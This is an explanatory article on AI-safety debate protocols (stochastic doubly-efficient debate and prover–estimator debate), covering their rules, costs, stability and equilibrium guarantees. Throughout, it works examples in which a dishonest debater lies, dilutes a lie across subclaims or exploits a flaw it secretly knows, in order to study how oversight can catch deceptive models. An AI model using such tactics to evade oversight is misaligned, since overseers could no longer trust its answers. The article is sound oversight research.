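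The paper contrasts an average with an XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes and 0 otherwise. The table adds a conjunction, which is true only if everyone says yes, and shows how far the result moves for 1,000 questions whose answers were certain before the shift.

| Shift in each answer's probability | One answer picked at random | All 1,000 must be yes | XOR of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
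| 0.001 points | 0.001 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 9.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 63 points | 43 points |

If one answer is picked at random, the probability of yes equals the average, so K is about 1. For the conjunction and the XOR, the smallest shifts grow about a thousandfold, so K is about 1,000.

Making the steps of a conjunction less certain doesn't avoid this. If each of T steps independently gets a yes with probability p, the whole argument succeeds with probability pᵀ. A small change in p is multiplied by a factor of about T × pᵀ⁻¹ in pᵀ. For the argument to count as a yes, pᵀ must be above 2/3, so this factor is more than two-thirds of T. With 1,000 steps, K is at least 667.

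Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that a very sensitive calculation, such as the XOR of survey answers, is hardly worth doing because estimates of human opinion always contain small errors. This is less convincing for the legal contracts that motivate the paper, since one bad passage can ruin a contract. If people's answers are reliable, Theorem 5.3 handles such a contract with a single question. If they are uncertain and every passage must be sound, K grows with the length of the contract.

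### Sampling each step together

For uncertain judgements, the debaters build the transcript one entry at a time. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
4. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
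5. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it by challenging Alice's probability.

Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.71. Their sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves a shared number of 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. If Alice chose the entry alone, she could always pick the outcome that helped her, and Bob could never prove that it hadn't come up by chance. The shared number is uniformly random as long as one of the two copies is honest, because neither copy knows the other's number.

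If Bob challenges a probability, the judge asks many people that question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two numbers are close enough; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges, the last entry decides the debate.

The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies:

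- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
- Measure the sources of variation between the studies.

Alice carries out the plan and records the evidence for each decision, such as the passages that led her to include a study. When she leaves a study out, she predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob thinks the prediction is wrong, he stops the debate, and human raters look at that one study. Nobody has to review the other studies or repeat the statistics.

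In a second version, covered by Theorem 7.2, the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps. Alice writes the plan herself and justifies each part. The debate covers both her justification and the way she carried out the plan.

By Theorem 6.2, an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Bob estimates every probability himself and challenges Alice when her figure is too far from his. If her figure is far off, he almost certainly challenges it and the judge almost certainly agrees with him. If all her figures are nearly right, the debate behaves like an honest run of the program with a slightly different oracle, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much this difference can change the final answer.

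### The price of a challenge

For this protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150 × K, rounded up. To settle a challenge, the judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers and rejects Alice's figure if it is off by 1/(4d) or more. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to one question (192 × 22,500 × 4.605).

| K | Human answers for one challenge | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
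| 1 | 20 million | 0.17 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 billion | 0.017 points |
| 100 | 200 billion | 0.0017 points |
| 1,000 | 20 trillion | 0.00017 points |

In the caffeine example, even with K = 1, Alice would win only if between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of raters saw a flaw. At 30 seconds per answer, the raters would need about 83 years of full-time work in total.

The debaters also have more to do, because an honest debater estimates each probability from 192 × d² × ln(100T) predicted answers. For a million-step program with K = 1, that is about 80 million predictions per step and 80 trillion in total. A system that could state accurate probabilities directly would not need to sample, but the theorem doesn't assume this ability.

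Without a debate, people could answer all the questions in the program themselves, which takes at most T answers per run. The debate takes a number proportional to K², so it saves human work on long programs only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps, before constant factors are included. With those factors, even a program with K = 1 must contain more than 20 million human judgements before the debate requires fewer human answers. For a conjunction of 1,000 steps, the debate would require 20 trillion answers instead of 1,000.

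Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make the constants small. The figure of 150 makes the allowances in the proof add up neatly to 2/5 (1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50). Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the 20 million answers to about 3.3 million. But better constants would not change the dependence on K², so long conjunctions would still require too many answers.

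They also checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the code, the Lean version counts only oracle queries as running time and doesn't cover memory. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

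The theorem covers only one kind of human error, random disagreement. If most people give the wrong answer to a question, the judge will enforce that answer, however many people it samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. They expect this to matter in practice because developers usually train a model to imitate human ratings from a limited sample, and the model will make its own mistakes.

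### Who can write out the argument?

All of these theorems require a full human-judgeable transcript, even though people never read most of it. Alice must be able to break her reasoning into steps that a person could check one at a time, and the transcript must be short enough for her to write and for Bob to check. The caffeine plan meets this condition because a patient reader could follow every decision. An expert's hunch about a physics problem doesn't meet it until someone turns the hunch into explicit steps.

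*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that AI reasoning should always have a version in human-sized steps. The thesis is the widely held view that a simple standard computer can imitate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, the version in human-sized steps should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own.

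The same post concedes that a polynomial can still be far too large. If an AI system finds an answer in a million steps and the version humans can judge takes the square of that, the transcript has a trillion steps, which would take about 32 years to write at 1,000 steps a second. The post gives the example of a language model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. The model applies the rule in moments, but a justification that people could check might be as long as the entire training data.

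In such a case the theorem still holds but is useless, because it limits the compute honesty requires only relative to the length of the human version. An honest Alice who knows the answer doesn't have enough compute to prove it. Li and colleagues therefore describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems than later protocols cover.

Alice could avoid this work by writing the short version and expanding only the step that Bob disputes, but this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2024 post models this problem with a second oracle for what the AI systems know and people don't. Because this oracle can return "I don't know", Alice can fill her short transcript with answers that neither debater can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had ended the 2023 paper by asking whether an honest debater could win efficiently without a full transcript that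 humans can judge.

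## How does prover–estimator debate work?

Prover–estimator debate lets Alice, the prover, win without a full transcript by giving Bob, the estimator, an easier job. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one at every split. Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next, and she gains only if she can tell whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. When neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument, Alice cannot reliably show that Bob's doubts are misplaced.

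Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which compares Bob to someone reviewing a large change to a program. The reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests of those parts. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by defining stability differently.

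### The rules in order

Before the debate starts, the designer fixes the width q, the depth d, a number ρ that describes how stable Alice's arguments must be, and a combining rule, which turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. For example, the rule might be to accept a claim if most of its subclaims are true. Rounds are numbered from d down to 0.

The debate opens with three steps:

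1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
3. The judge's software draws a random yes or no with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives an initial reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Each round k from d down to 1 then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
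2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the combining rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. Alice receives a consistency reward of (1/ρᵏ) × (her +1, 0 or −1) × (the result − p).
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and Bob is committed to the probability that his distribution gave it.

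In round 0 a human settles the remaining claim. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and she receives that +1, 0 or −1 times the difference between the human verdict and p. The human looks at a small piece of Alice's proof, which a copy of Alice supplies without having seen the debate. This forces all her answers at the lowest level to come from a single proof. Her payoff is the sum of all these rewards, and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. (The paper's summary of the rules leaves the initial reward out of the sum, but both of its proofs include it.)

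The joint distribution contains more information than a list of separate probabilities. Suppose Bob thinks each of three subclaims is two-thirds likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 30 per cent. If he instead believes that exactly one is false but doesn't know which, each is still two-thirds likely to be true, but the chance that all three are true is zero. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument needs to be able to express the second belief.

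Alice must also name the direction of Bob's error before he sees the new subclaims. Bob may honestly start at 50 per cent and then move to 0 or 100 once the subclaims make the answer obvious. If Alice could wait for his new probabilities, she would collect half the round's available reward each time this happened. Because she commits first, she gains from the change only if she could predict it.

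### A debate about three trials

Suppose Alice claims that at least two of three clinical trials found a drug effective, and all three did. The debate has one split (d = 1), each trial's result is a subclaim, and the combining rule is a majority vote. ρ is 1.5 because Bob can make the majority false only by doubting two trials at once. If he spreads that doubt evenly over the three possible pairs, each subclaim is false with probability 2/3, and 1.5 times 2/3 is 1.

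With ρ = 1.5, the initial reward is 1/1.5², or 0.444. The consistency reward has a weight of 0.667 and the final reward a weight of 1. Alice answers yes and always says that Bob's probabilities are too low.

If Bob is honest, he assigns 100 per cent to the main claim and all three trials. Alice gets the initial reward of 0.444 and nothing afterwards, since Bob makes no errors for her to point out.

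If Bob denies the main claim, giving it 0 per cent, Alice loses the initial reward. If he then admits that all three trials found the drug effective, his new probabilities imply that the main claim is certainly true, which contradicts his earlier 0 per cent. Alice collects the full consistency reward of 0.667. If he keeps lying, he needs a distribution in which at least two trials always failed. His safest choice is to say that two failed but he can't tell which. This is consistent with his first answer, so Alice gets no consistency reward. But each trial now has a probability of only 1/3, and when the human confirms one, Alice receives 1 − 1/3, or 0.667 again.

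Both lies leave Alice with more than the 0.444 she gets when Bob is honest, and since her gain is his loss, Bob does best by telling the truth. Giving the main claim 50 per cent doesn't help him either, because Alice then ends up with at least 0.556. He can also accept the main claim at first and then claim that two trials failed. In that case Alice keeps her initial 0.444, loses 0.667 in the consistency check because she called his first probability too low, and wins 0.667 back from the human. She is left with 0.444, the same as if he had been honest.

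Now suppose the claim is that all three trials found the drug effective, and the rewards stay the same. One failed trial would make this false. Bob denies the main claim and says that exactly one trial failed, but he doesn't know which. Each trial then has a 2/3 probability of having found the drug effective, and Alice earns only 0.333 when the human confirms that one did.

| Main claim is true if | Bob's behaviour | Initial reward | Consistency reward | Final reward | Alice's total |
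|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most trials succeeded | Honest | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Most trials succeeded | Denies the main claim, then turns truthful | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Most trials succeeded | Denies the main claim and keeps lying | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| All trials succeeded | Honest | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| All trials succeeded | Denies the main claim, then turns truthful | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
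| All trials succeeded | Denies the main claim and keeps lying | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the last row, Bob succeeded by lying. Alice told the truth, knew every subclaim was true and played well, but Bob still pushed her below 0.444 by turning a complete lie about the main claim into a lie of only one-third about each subclaim. The stability condition, which bounds how far small errors in subclaims can shift the claim above, rules this out. The conjunction of three has a ρ of 3, so it isn't stable enough for rewards designed for a ρ of 1.5.

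Raising ρ to 3 would make honesty Bob's best strategy again, but it would lower an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff from 0.444 to 0.111. The proportional drop is much larger in deeper debates. For conjunctions of ten subclaims, ρ has to be 10, so the guaranteed payoff after four levels is 1/10⁵, or 0.00001, compared with 0.13 if ρ were 1.5.

### Why the rewards grow

Each reward is weighted more heavily than the one before, by a factor of ρ, to make up for Bob's ability to dilute a lie as the debate goes deeper.

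Suppose a debate has four levels and ρ = 1.5, and Bob assigns a probability of 0 per cent to a true main claim, an error of 100 points. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 100/1.5, or 66.7 points, on one of its subclaims, and Alice picks the one where he is most wrong. After the next split, his error there can shrink to 44.4 points, and so on. The table shows what Alice earns from catching him, depending on when he starts answering truthfully.

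| Bob turns truthful in | His error on the current claim | Weight of the reward | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 100 points | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Round 3 | 66.7 points | 0.296 | 0.198 |
| Round 2 | 44.4 points | 0.444 | 0.198 |
| Round 1 | 29.6 points | 0.667 | 0.198 |
| Round 0, when the human decides | 19.8 points | 1 | 0.198 |

An honest Bob would have left her 1/1.5⁵, or 0.132, so he loses the same amount from the lie whenever it ends. If every reward had a weight of 1, Bob would save a whole point by denying the main claim and lose only 0.198 by lying until the last round.

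The general proof turns this into a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Write r for 1/ρ, ε<sub>d+1</sub> for the error in Bob's first probability, and ε<sub>k</sub> for his largest error on any subclaim in round k. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim where his error is largest. Compared with being honest, Bob's expected gain or loss has three parts:

- At the start he gains rᵈ⁺¹ε<sub>d+1</sub>, because a false probability reduces Alice's initial reward.
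- In each round k from d to 1, he gains at most rᵏ(ρε<sub>k</sub> − ε<sub>k+1</sub>). The second term is his existing error on the current claim, which Alice has correctly identified. The first is the largest error his new probabilities can produce in that claim if the split is ρ-stable.
- In round 0 he loses ε<sub>1</sub>, because the human judges the subclaim from round 1 on which he was most wrong.

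With two levels, the sum is

r³ε₃ + r²(ρε₂ − ε₃) + r(ρε₁ − ε₂) − ε₁.

Since r times ρ is 1, this equals r³ε₃ − r²ε₃ + rε₂ − rε₂ + ε₁ − ε₁. The errors in the middle cancel, and only (r³ − r²)ε₃ remains. For any depth the result is

(rᵈ⁺¹ − rᵈ) × ε<sub>d+1</sub>,

which is negative whenever ρ is above 1 and Bob's first probability is wrong. Bob therefore can't do better than be honest, and an honest Alice always gets at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. In the paper's printed sum the term for the human judgement appears as +ε₀, where it should be −ε₁, but the printed result is correct.

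Alice can get this payoff simply by saying that Bob's probability is too low when the right answer to the current claim is yes, and too high when it is no. To do this, she must know the right answer to every subclaim, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call A-provability. The argument holds however much computing power Bob has, because no amount of it lets him change the sum.

### How Bob defends himself without finding the flaw

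Now suppose Alice is lying. She claims that ten subclaims are all true, but one is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which one.

An honest Bob can say exactly what he knows. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 per cent. After Alice lists the subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His two statements agree, so Alice earns no reward from the consistency check. She has to pick one of the subclaims, all of which Bob has given a probability of 90 per cent, and say whether that is too low or too high.

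If she says "too low", she earns 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth. If she says "too high", the signs reverse. Her average gain is zero either way. If she splits the subclaim into ten more and hides the error again, Bob gives each new piece 99 per cent. Saying "too low" then earns her 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses her 0.99 in the other, which also averages zero.

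Bob can treat the RSA example the same way. He rejects the main claim and states how likely each of Alice's intervals is to contain a factor. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't reliably point to an interval where he is wrong.

The proof generalises this using a concept from research on prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it could mean for a program to give a patient a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years, when the patient will either survive or not. They imagined a medical board that audits the program. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's predictions. If the board can't tell which kind it has, nothing it could observe would refute the predictions.

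Such predictions can be far from the truth in every case. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half to die, but no feasible calculation can tell the two groups apart. Predicting a 50 per cent chance of survival is then wrong for every patient, but it is the best that anyone with limited computing power can do.

In a debate, Alice is the board. Any way she might choose a subclaim and a direction is a test of Bob's probabilities. His distribution passes if, for every test f that she could run,

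|average of f on the true answers − average of f on draws from Bob's distribution| < δ,

where δ is a small number and the average runs over many questions. The difference between these two averages is also what Alice earns by betting against his probabilities. If she could recognise a group of subclaims to which Bob gives 90 per cent, but of which only 60 per cent are true, she would say "too high" and earn 0.3 per debate on average. If Bob's distribution passes every test, there is no such group for her to find.

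Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the audit. In the first and weakest, the board doesn't see the predictions. In the second, it sees the prediction for each patient. In the third, it can query the program about any patient, and in the fourth, it can read the program's code. Debate corresponds to the second version, since Alice sees the probabilities Bob gives for the claims in front of her.

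The limit on her total payoff follows in three steps:

- In the initial reward, a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer about as often as the truth does. On average she therefore gets about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly.
- If the consistency check used the true answers to the subclaims, her reward would depend only on how well she had spotted an error in Bob's earlier probability, and it would average less than δ.
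- The check actually uses draws from Bob's new distribution. Applying the combining rule to them is another test she could run, so using draws in place of the truth changes the average by less than δ. Her average reward in any round is therefore below 2δ.

To show that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice has a test that distinguishes his draws from the truth, they shift his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, then look for another such test. This is online gradient descent, a standard method whose known properties limit how many corrections it can take. The finished Bob consists of these corrections, each of which uses Alice's own abilities, so he needs more computation than she does by a bounded factor. The bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims per split.

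Nobody could run this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves that for every Alice, a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him by other means.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. Suppose that in the example with ten subclaims, she secretly knows which one is false. She can choose it, say that Bob's 90 per cent is too high, and earn 0.9 by exposing the flaw in her own argument. With the rewards from the three trials, she would earn about twice as much from this lie as from an honest debate. A commenter asked about such a case in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), and Irving replied that the setting gives both debaters the same heuristics. If Alice were a very different or stronger model, he wrote, we should expect her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. He thinks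 Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if the two are similar and Bob can also see her context or her reasoning.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The theorems cover questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a polynomial-time procedure could check with the help of human answers. Both cases need proofs because Alice may answer either way and must then defend her answer. V is her total payoff, and μ is the distribution from which the training questions come.

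Theorem 6.1 has a completeness part and a soundness part. For completeness, suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her decomposition for all but a fraction γ of the questions, and the decomposition is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then there is an Alice who, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, gets

E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any Bob, however powerful. The average here is only over the random draws within the debate, so the guarantee holds separately for each of those questions.

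For soundness, the theorem states that for every Alice there is a Bob of limited size for whom

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

This average covers both the questions drawn from μ and the random draws, and a larger Bob can make the allowance η smaller. In the example with d = 1 and ρ = 1.5, an honest Alice is guaranteed 0.444. If η is 0.01, an Alice who answers 90 per cent of questions correctly can't average more than 0.41 against a good Bob.

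Theorem 6.2 turns these two bounds into a statement about the outcome of training. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. If three conditions hold for a small number ε, then at every such equilibrium

P(Alice's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

First, A-provability and ρ-stability may each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. Second, η equals ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Third, each player's payoff is less than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ below its best possible payoff.

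The proof compares Alice's payoffs from two strategies. She gets at least about (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she plays honestly, and at most (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus small terms if she answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly. If γ were 5ε or more, she could gain more by switching to honesty than the equilibrium allows.

For ε = 1 per cent, the theorem guarantees more than 95 per cent correct answers, but its conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρᵈ⁺¹ is 256. Alice's decomposition and her ability to answer its subclaims may then each be unstable on at most one question in 25,600. Training must also bring each player within 0.00004 of its best payoff, when the final reward alone can be worth 1.

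The order of play follows from the two halves of the proof. An honest Alice has one strategy that succeeds against every Bob, so she can safely go first. Bob only has to fool one particular Alice with his probabilities, so the proof can construct him only after her strategy is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

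The gap between honest and dishonest payoffs also determines how long it takes to detect a lie in training. With q subclaims per split and d levels, a random search for a single flaw takes qᵈ debates on average, or about 970,000 when q is 99 and d is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates prover–estimator debate needs to give a useful training signal is proportional to ρᵈ. For majority votes in which two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4, so ρᵈ is about 64 with three levels.

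### Losing usefulness without losing safety

The soundness proof doesn't depend on stability. If Alice defends a false answer with an unstable argument, Bob can still give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth, and she still earns almost nothing. Stability matters only when Alice is telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe it as a requirement for usefulness, but not for safety.

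A longer conjunction shows what happens without it. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true, and the rewards are set using ρ = 1.5. Bob denies her conclusion and says that one step is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice knows that every step is right, so she picks one and says Bob's estimate is too low. When the human confirms the step, she earns only 0.01, although the protocol was supposed to guarantee her 0.444.

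If one of the 100 steps is false and neither debater knows which, the debate looks the same 99 times out of 100. Bob makes the same statements, the human confirms the chosen step, and Alice earns 0.01. In the remaining debate she loses 0.99, which brings her average to zero. A judge who rewarded the correct argument well would reward the false one almost as well, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both.

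Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, even if she knows many unstable ones. Unstable arguments receive less reward, so training should push her towards the stable one. A programmer in her position would supply overlapping tests, so that a reviewer who doubts any single test still has good reason to trust the code. If every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol can't reward the right answer, even when both debaters know it is right.

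This resolves only half of the problem that Barnes and Christiano described, since the protocol still rejects long, conjunctive honest arguments along with obfuscated ones. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes wrote that she was really impressed by the technical work, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Irving agreed. Barnes also thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving still listed obfuscated arguments among the obstacles to scalable oversight and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

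The claim that only usefulness is at stake also assumes that the developer checks Alice's average payoff before relying on her answers. Alice has to answer yes or no to every question, even when she has no stable argument, and the protocol may then give her little reason to prefer the right answer. The developer can detect this from her average payoff, because the soundness bound also implies a minimum accuracy for a given average against a good Bob. In the example with ρ = 1.5 and d = 1, an average of 0.40 implies that she answers at least about 90 per cent of questions correctly. A developer who sees a much lower average should not rely on her answers. A high average is little evidence of accuracy if Bob is badly trained, because a dishonest Alice will also get too high a payoff against a weak Bob.

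Neither the average nor the payoff from a single debate shows which answers are wrong. In the example with ten subclaims and one hidden error, Alice defends a false answer and still gets a small positive payoff in nine debates out of ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as a random quantity that is imperfectly correlated with correctness. Over many debates it gives Alice a reason to be honest, but it can't show whether she was right about a particular question. The guarantee also applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions.

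In July 2026 they wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary and that proving this was an open question. By October, four of the paper's six authors had designed another protocol for the same class of problems, in which soundness holds for every question. In the paper on the new protocol, Li and colleagues also criticise the reliance on Stackelberg equilibria, because the strategy Bob needs to defeat a given dishonest Alice may depend on hers in complicated ways. They expect training to be much more stable when each side has a single honest strategy that works against any opponent.

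## What does stability mean, and how is it calculated?

ρ measures how much an error can grow as it passes from the subclaims to the claim above them. Prover–estimator debate guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so the guarantee is weak unless ρ is small. For simple combining rules, a few lines of arithmetic give the exact value of ρ.

### The definition of July 2026

Consider a single split into q subclaims with a combining rule M. Let z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let z be a list drawn at random from some distribution, such as Bob's. In the corrected version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the split ρ-stable if, for every distribution of z,

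P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρ × maxᵢ P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*).

The left side is the probability that the combined result is wrong. The right side uses the highest error rate among the subclaims, where a subclaim's error rate is how often its answer is wrong, regardless of the others. If no subclaim is wrong more than 2 per cent of the time and ρ is 3, the combined result is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time.

The definition limits only these individual error rates, so the errors may be correlated in any way. Suppose nine subclaims are all true, the rule is a majority vote, and each subclaim comes out wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time, because five errors rarely coincide. If all nine subclaims go wrong together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Bob can raise this to 18 per cent by making exactly five subclaims,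 chosen at random, wrong 18 per cent of the time and none wrong otherwise. Each subclaim is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time (five-ninths of 18), so the ρ of this split is at least 1.8.

The definition has to allow for this because Bob chooses the joint distribution. Alice can challenge him on only one subclaim, so his best strategy is to keep the error on each subclaim small while making the error in the result as large as possible.

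ρ can't be less than 1 unless the combining rule always gives the same result. Under any other rule, Bob can make all the errors he needs happen at the same time, as in the case where all nine go wrong together, so the result can be wrong as often as the subclaims are.

The definition of stability includes the correct answers, so the same rule can be stable for one claim and unstable for another. The condition must also hold at every split Alice may reach, because an honest Alice always follows Bob's largest error, which lets him steer her towards whichever split suits him.

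### Calculating ρ

The smallest ρ that satisfies the definition equals the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied for other reasons. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, investigate how easily changes to the input of a yes-or-no function can change its output. Here the input is the true-or-false answers to the subclaims, and flipping certain sets of answers changes the output. Each such set gets a weight, and for every subclaim, the weights of the sets containing it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit.

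The same limit applies to Bob's errors. Whenever he draws a list of answers, the wrong ones form a set of flips. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then for any one subclaim, the probabilities of the overturning sets that contain it add up to at most ε. Dividing those probabilities by ε gives a permitted set of weights, so the chance of a wrong result is at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity. If this maximum is at most 1, Bob can reach it by using the best weights.

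When nine subclaims are all true, flipping any five of them overturns the majority. There are 126 such sets of five, and each subclaim appears in 70 of them. If each set gets a weight of 1/70, every subclaim reaches its limit, and the total weight is 126/70, or 1.8.

A second calculation shows that no other choice of weights gives a higher total. It puts weights on the subclaims instead, so that every overturning set has a total weight of at least 1. Kulkarni and Tal call such an assignment a fractional certificate, and the smallest possible total weight across all subclaims equals the fractional block sensitivity. A weight of 1/5 on each of the nine subclaims meets the requirement and adds up to 1.8, which matches the first total, so 1.8 is exact.

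The same method gives these values for nine subclaims:

| Combining rule | Correct answers | Fewest flips that overturn the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 9 true | Any 1 of the 9 | 9 |
| All must be true | 8 true, 1 false | The 1 false subclaim | 1 |
| Majority | 9 true | Any 5 of the 9 | 1.8 |
| Majority | 6 true, 3 false | Any 2 of the 6 true subclaims | 3 |
| Majority | 5 true, 4 false | Any 1 of the 5 true subclaims | 5 |

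In each row, ρ is the number of subclaims that support the result divided by the number that must flip to overturn it. By this measure, a five-to-four majority is almost three times as fragile as a unanimous result from nine subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drug trials. If two-thirds of the trials find that a drug works and the majority decides, ρ is 4. With 60 trials, 40 are favourable, and ten of those, a quarter, must flip before the favourable trials stop being a majority. In the table, a two-thirds majority has a ρ of 3 because there are only nine subclaims, so the one and a half flips needed are rounded up to two.

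Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. That check is cruder than ρ because it reveals only whether a single study can decide the outcome. If six of nine studies are favourable, leaving out any one still leaves at least five of eight, so the conclusion passes. It would also pass if all nine were favourable, although ρ is 3 in one case and 1.8 in the other.

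The table also shows that a conjunction is harder to affirm than to refute. Suppose the question is whether all nine clauses of a contract are enforceable. If they are, Bob can deny it and be wrong by only one-ninth on each clause. If clause 7 is unenforceable and Alice knows it, she answers no and points to that clause. Bob then has to call clause 7 enforceable to defend the contract, so he can't spread the error across the other clauses. With 100 clauses, ρ would be 100 for the true conjunction and still 1 for the refuted one.

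The refutation is easy only if Alice knows which clause fails, and in an obfuscated argument nobody does. Conversely, a claim that at least one of nine subclaims is true is easy to affirm with a known example, but denying it requires all nine to be false, which gives a ρ of 9.

### What ρ costs in a deep tree

A tree with nine subclaims per split and five levels has 59,049 leaves. The table shows how the type of split affects what Alice can earn. The last column applies the equilibrium theorem with ε set to 1 per cent. It shows how often Alice's argument can be unstable, or her answers to the subclaims wrong, with the theorem still guaranteeing more than 95 per cent correct answers.

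| Every split is | ρ | ρᵈ⁺¹ | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff | Each condition may fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conjunction, all true | 9 | 531,441 | 0.0000019 | 1 question in 53 million |
| A majority of five to four | 5 | 15,625 | 0.000064 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| A majority of six to three | 3 | 729 | 0.0014 | 1 in 73,000 |
| A unanimous majority | 1.8 | 34 | 0.029 | 1 in 3,400 |

For the conjunctions, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is proportional to ρᵈ, which is 59,049. Bob would need about as many debates to find a single flaw by picking leaves at random, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number needed. For the six-to-three majority, ρᵈ is 243.

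This matters because a conjunction is the standard way to split a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that any proof a machine can check in T steps decomposes naturally. The transcript is correct if its first and second halves are both correct, and each half splits the same way. Each split is a conjunction of two claims, so ρ is 2, and the depth d is log₂ T. Therefore ρᵈ⁺¹ = 2 × 2^(log₂ T) = 2T. For a transcript of about a million steps, an honest Alice can count on a payoff of only one two-millionth, and training needs about as many debates as there are steps.

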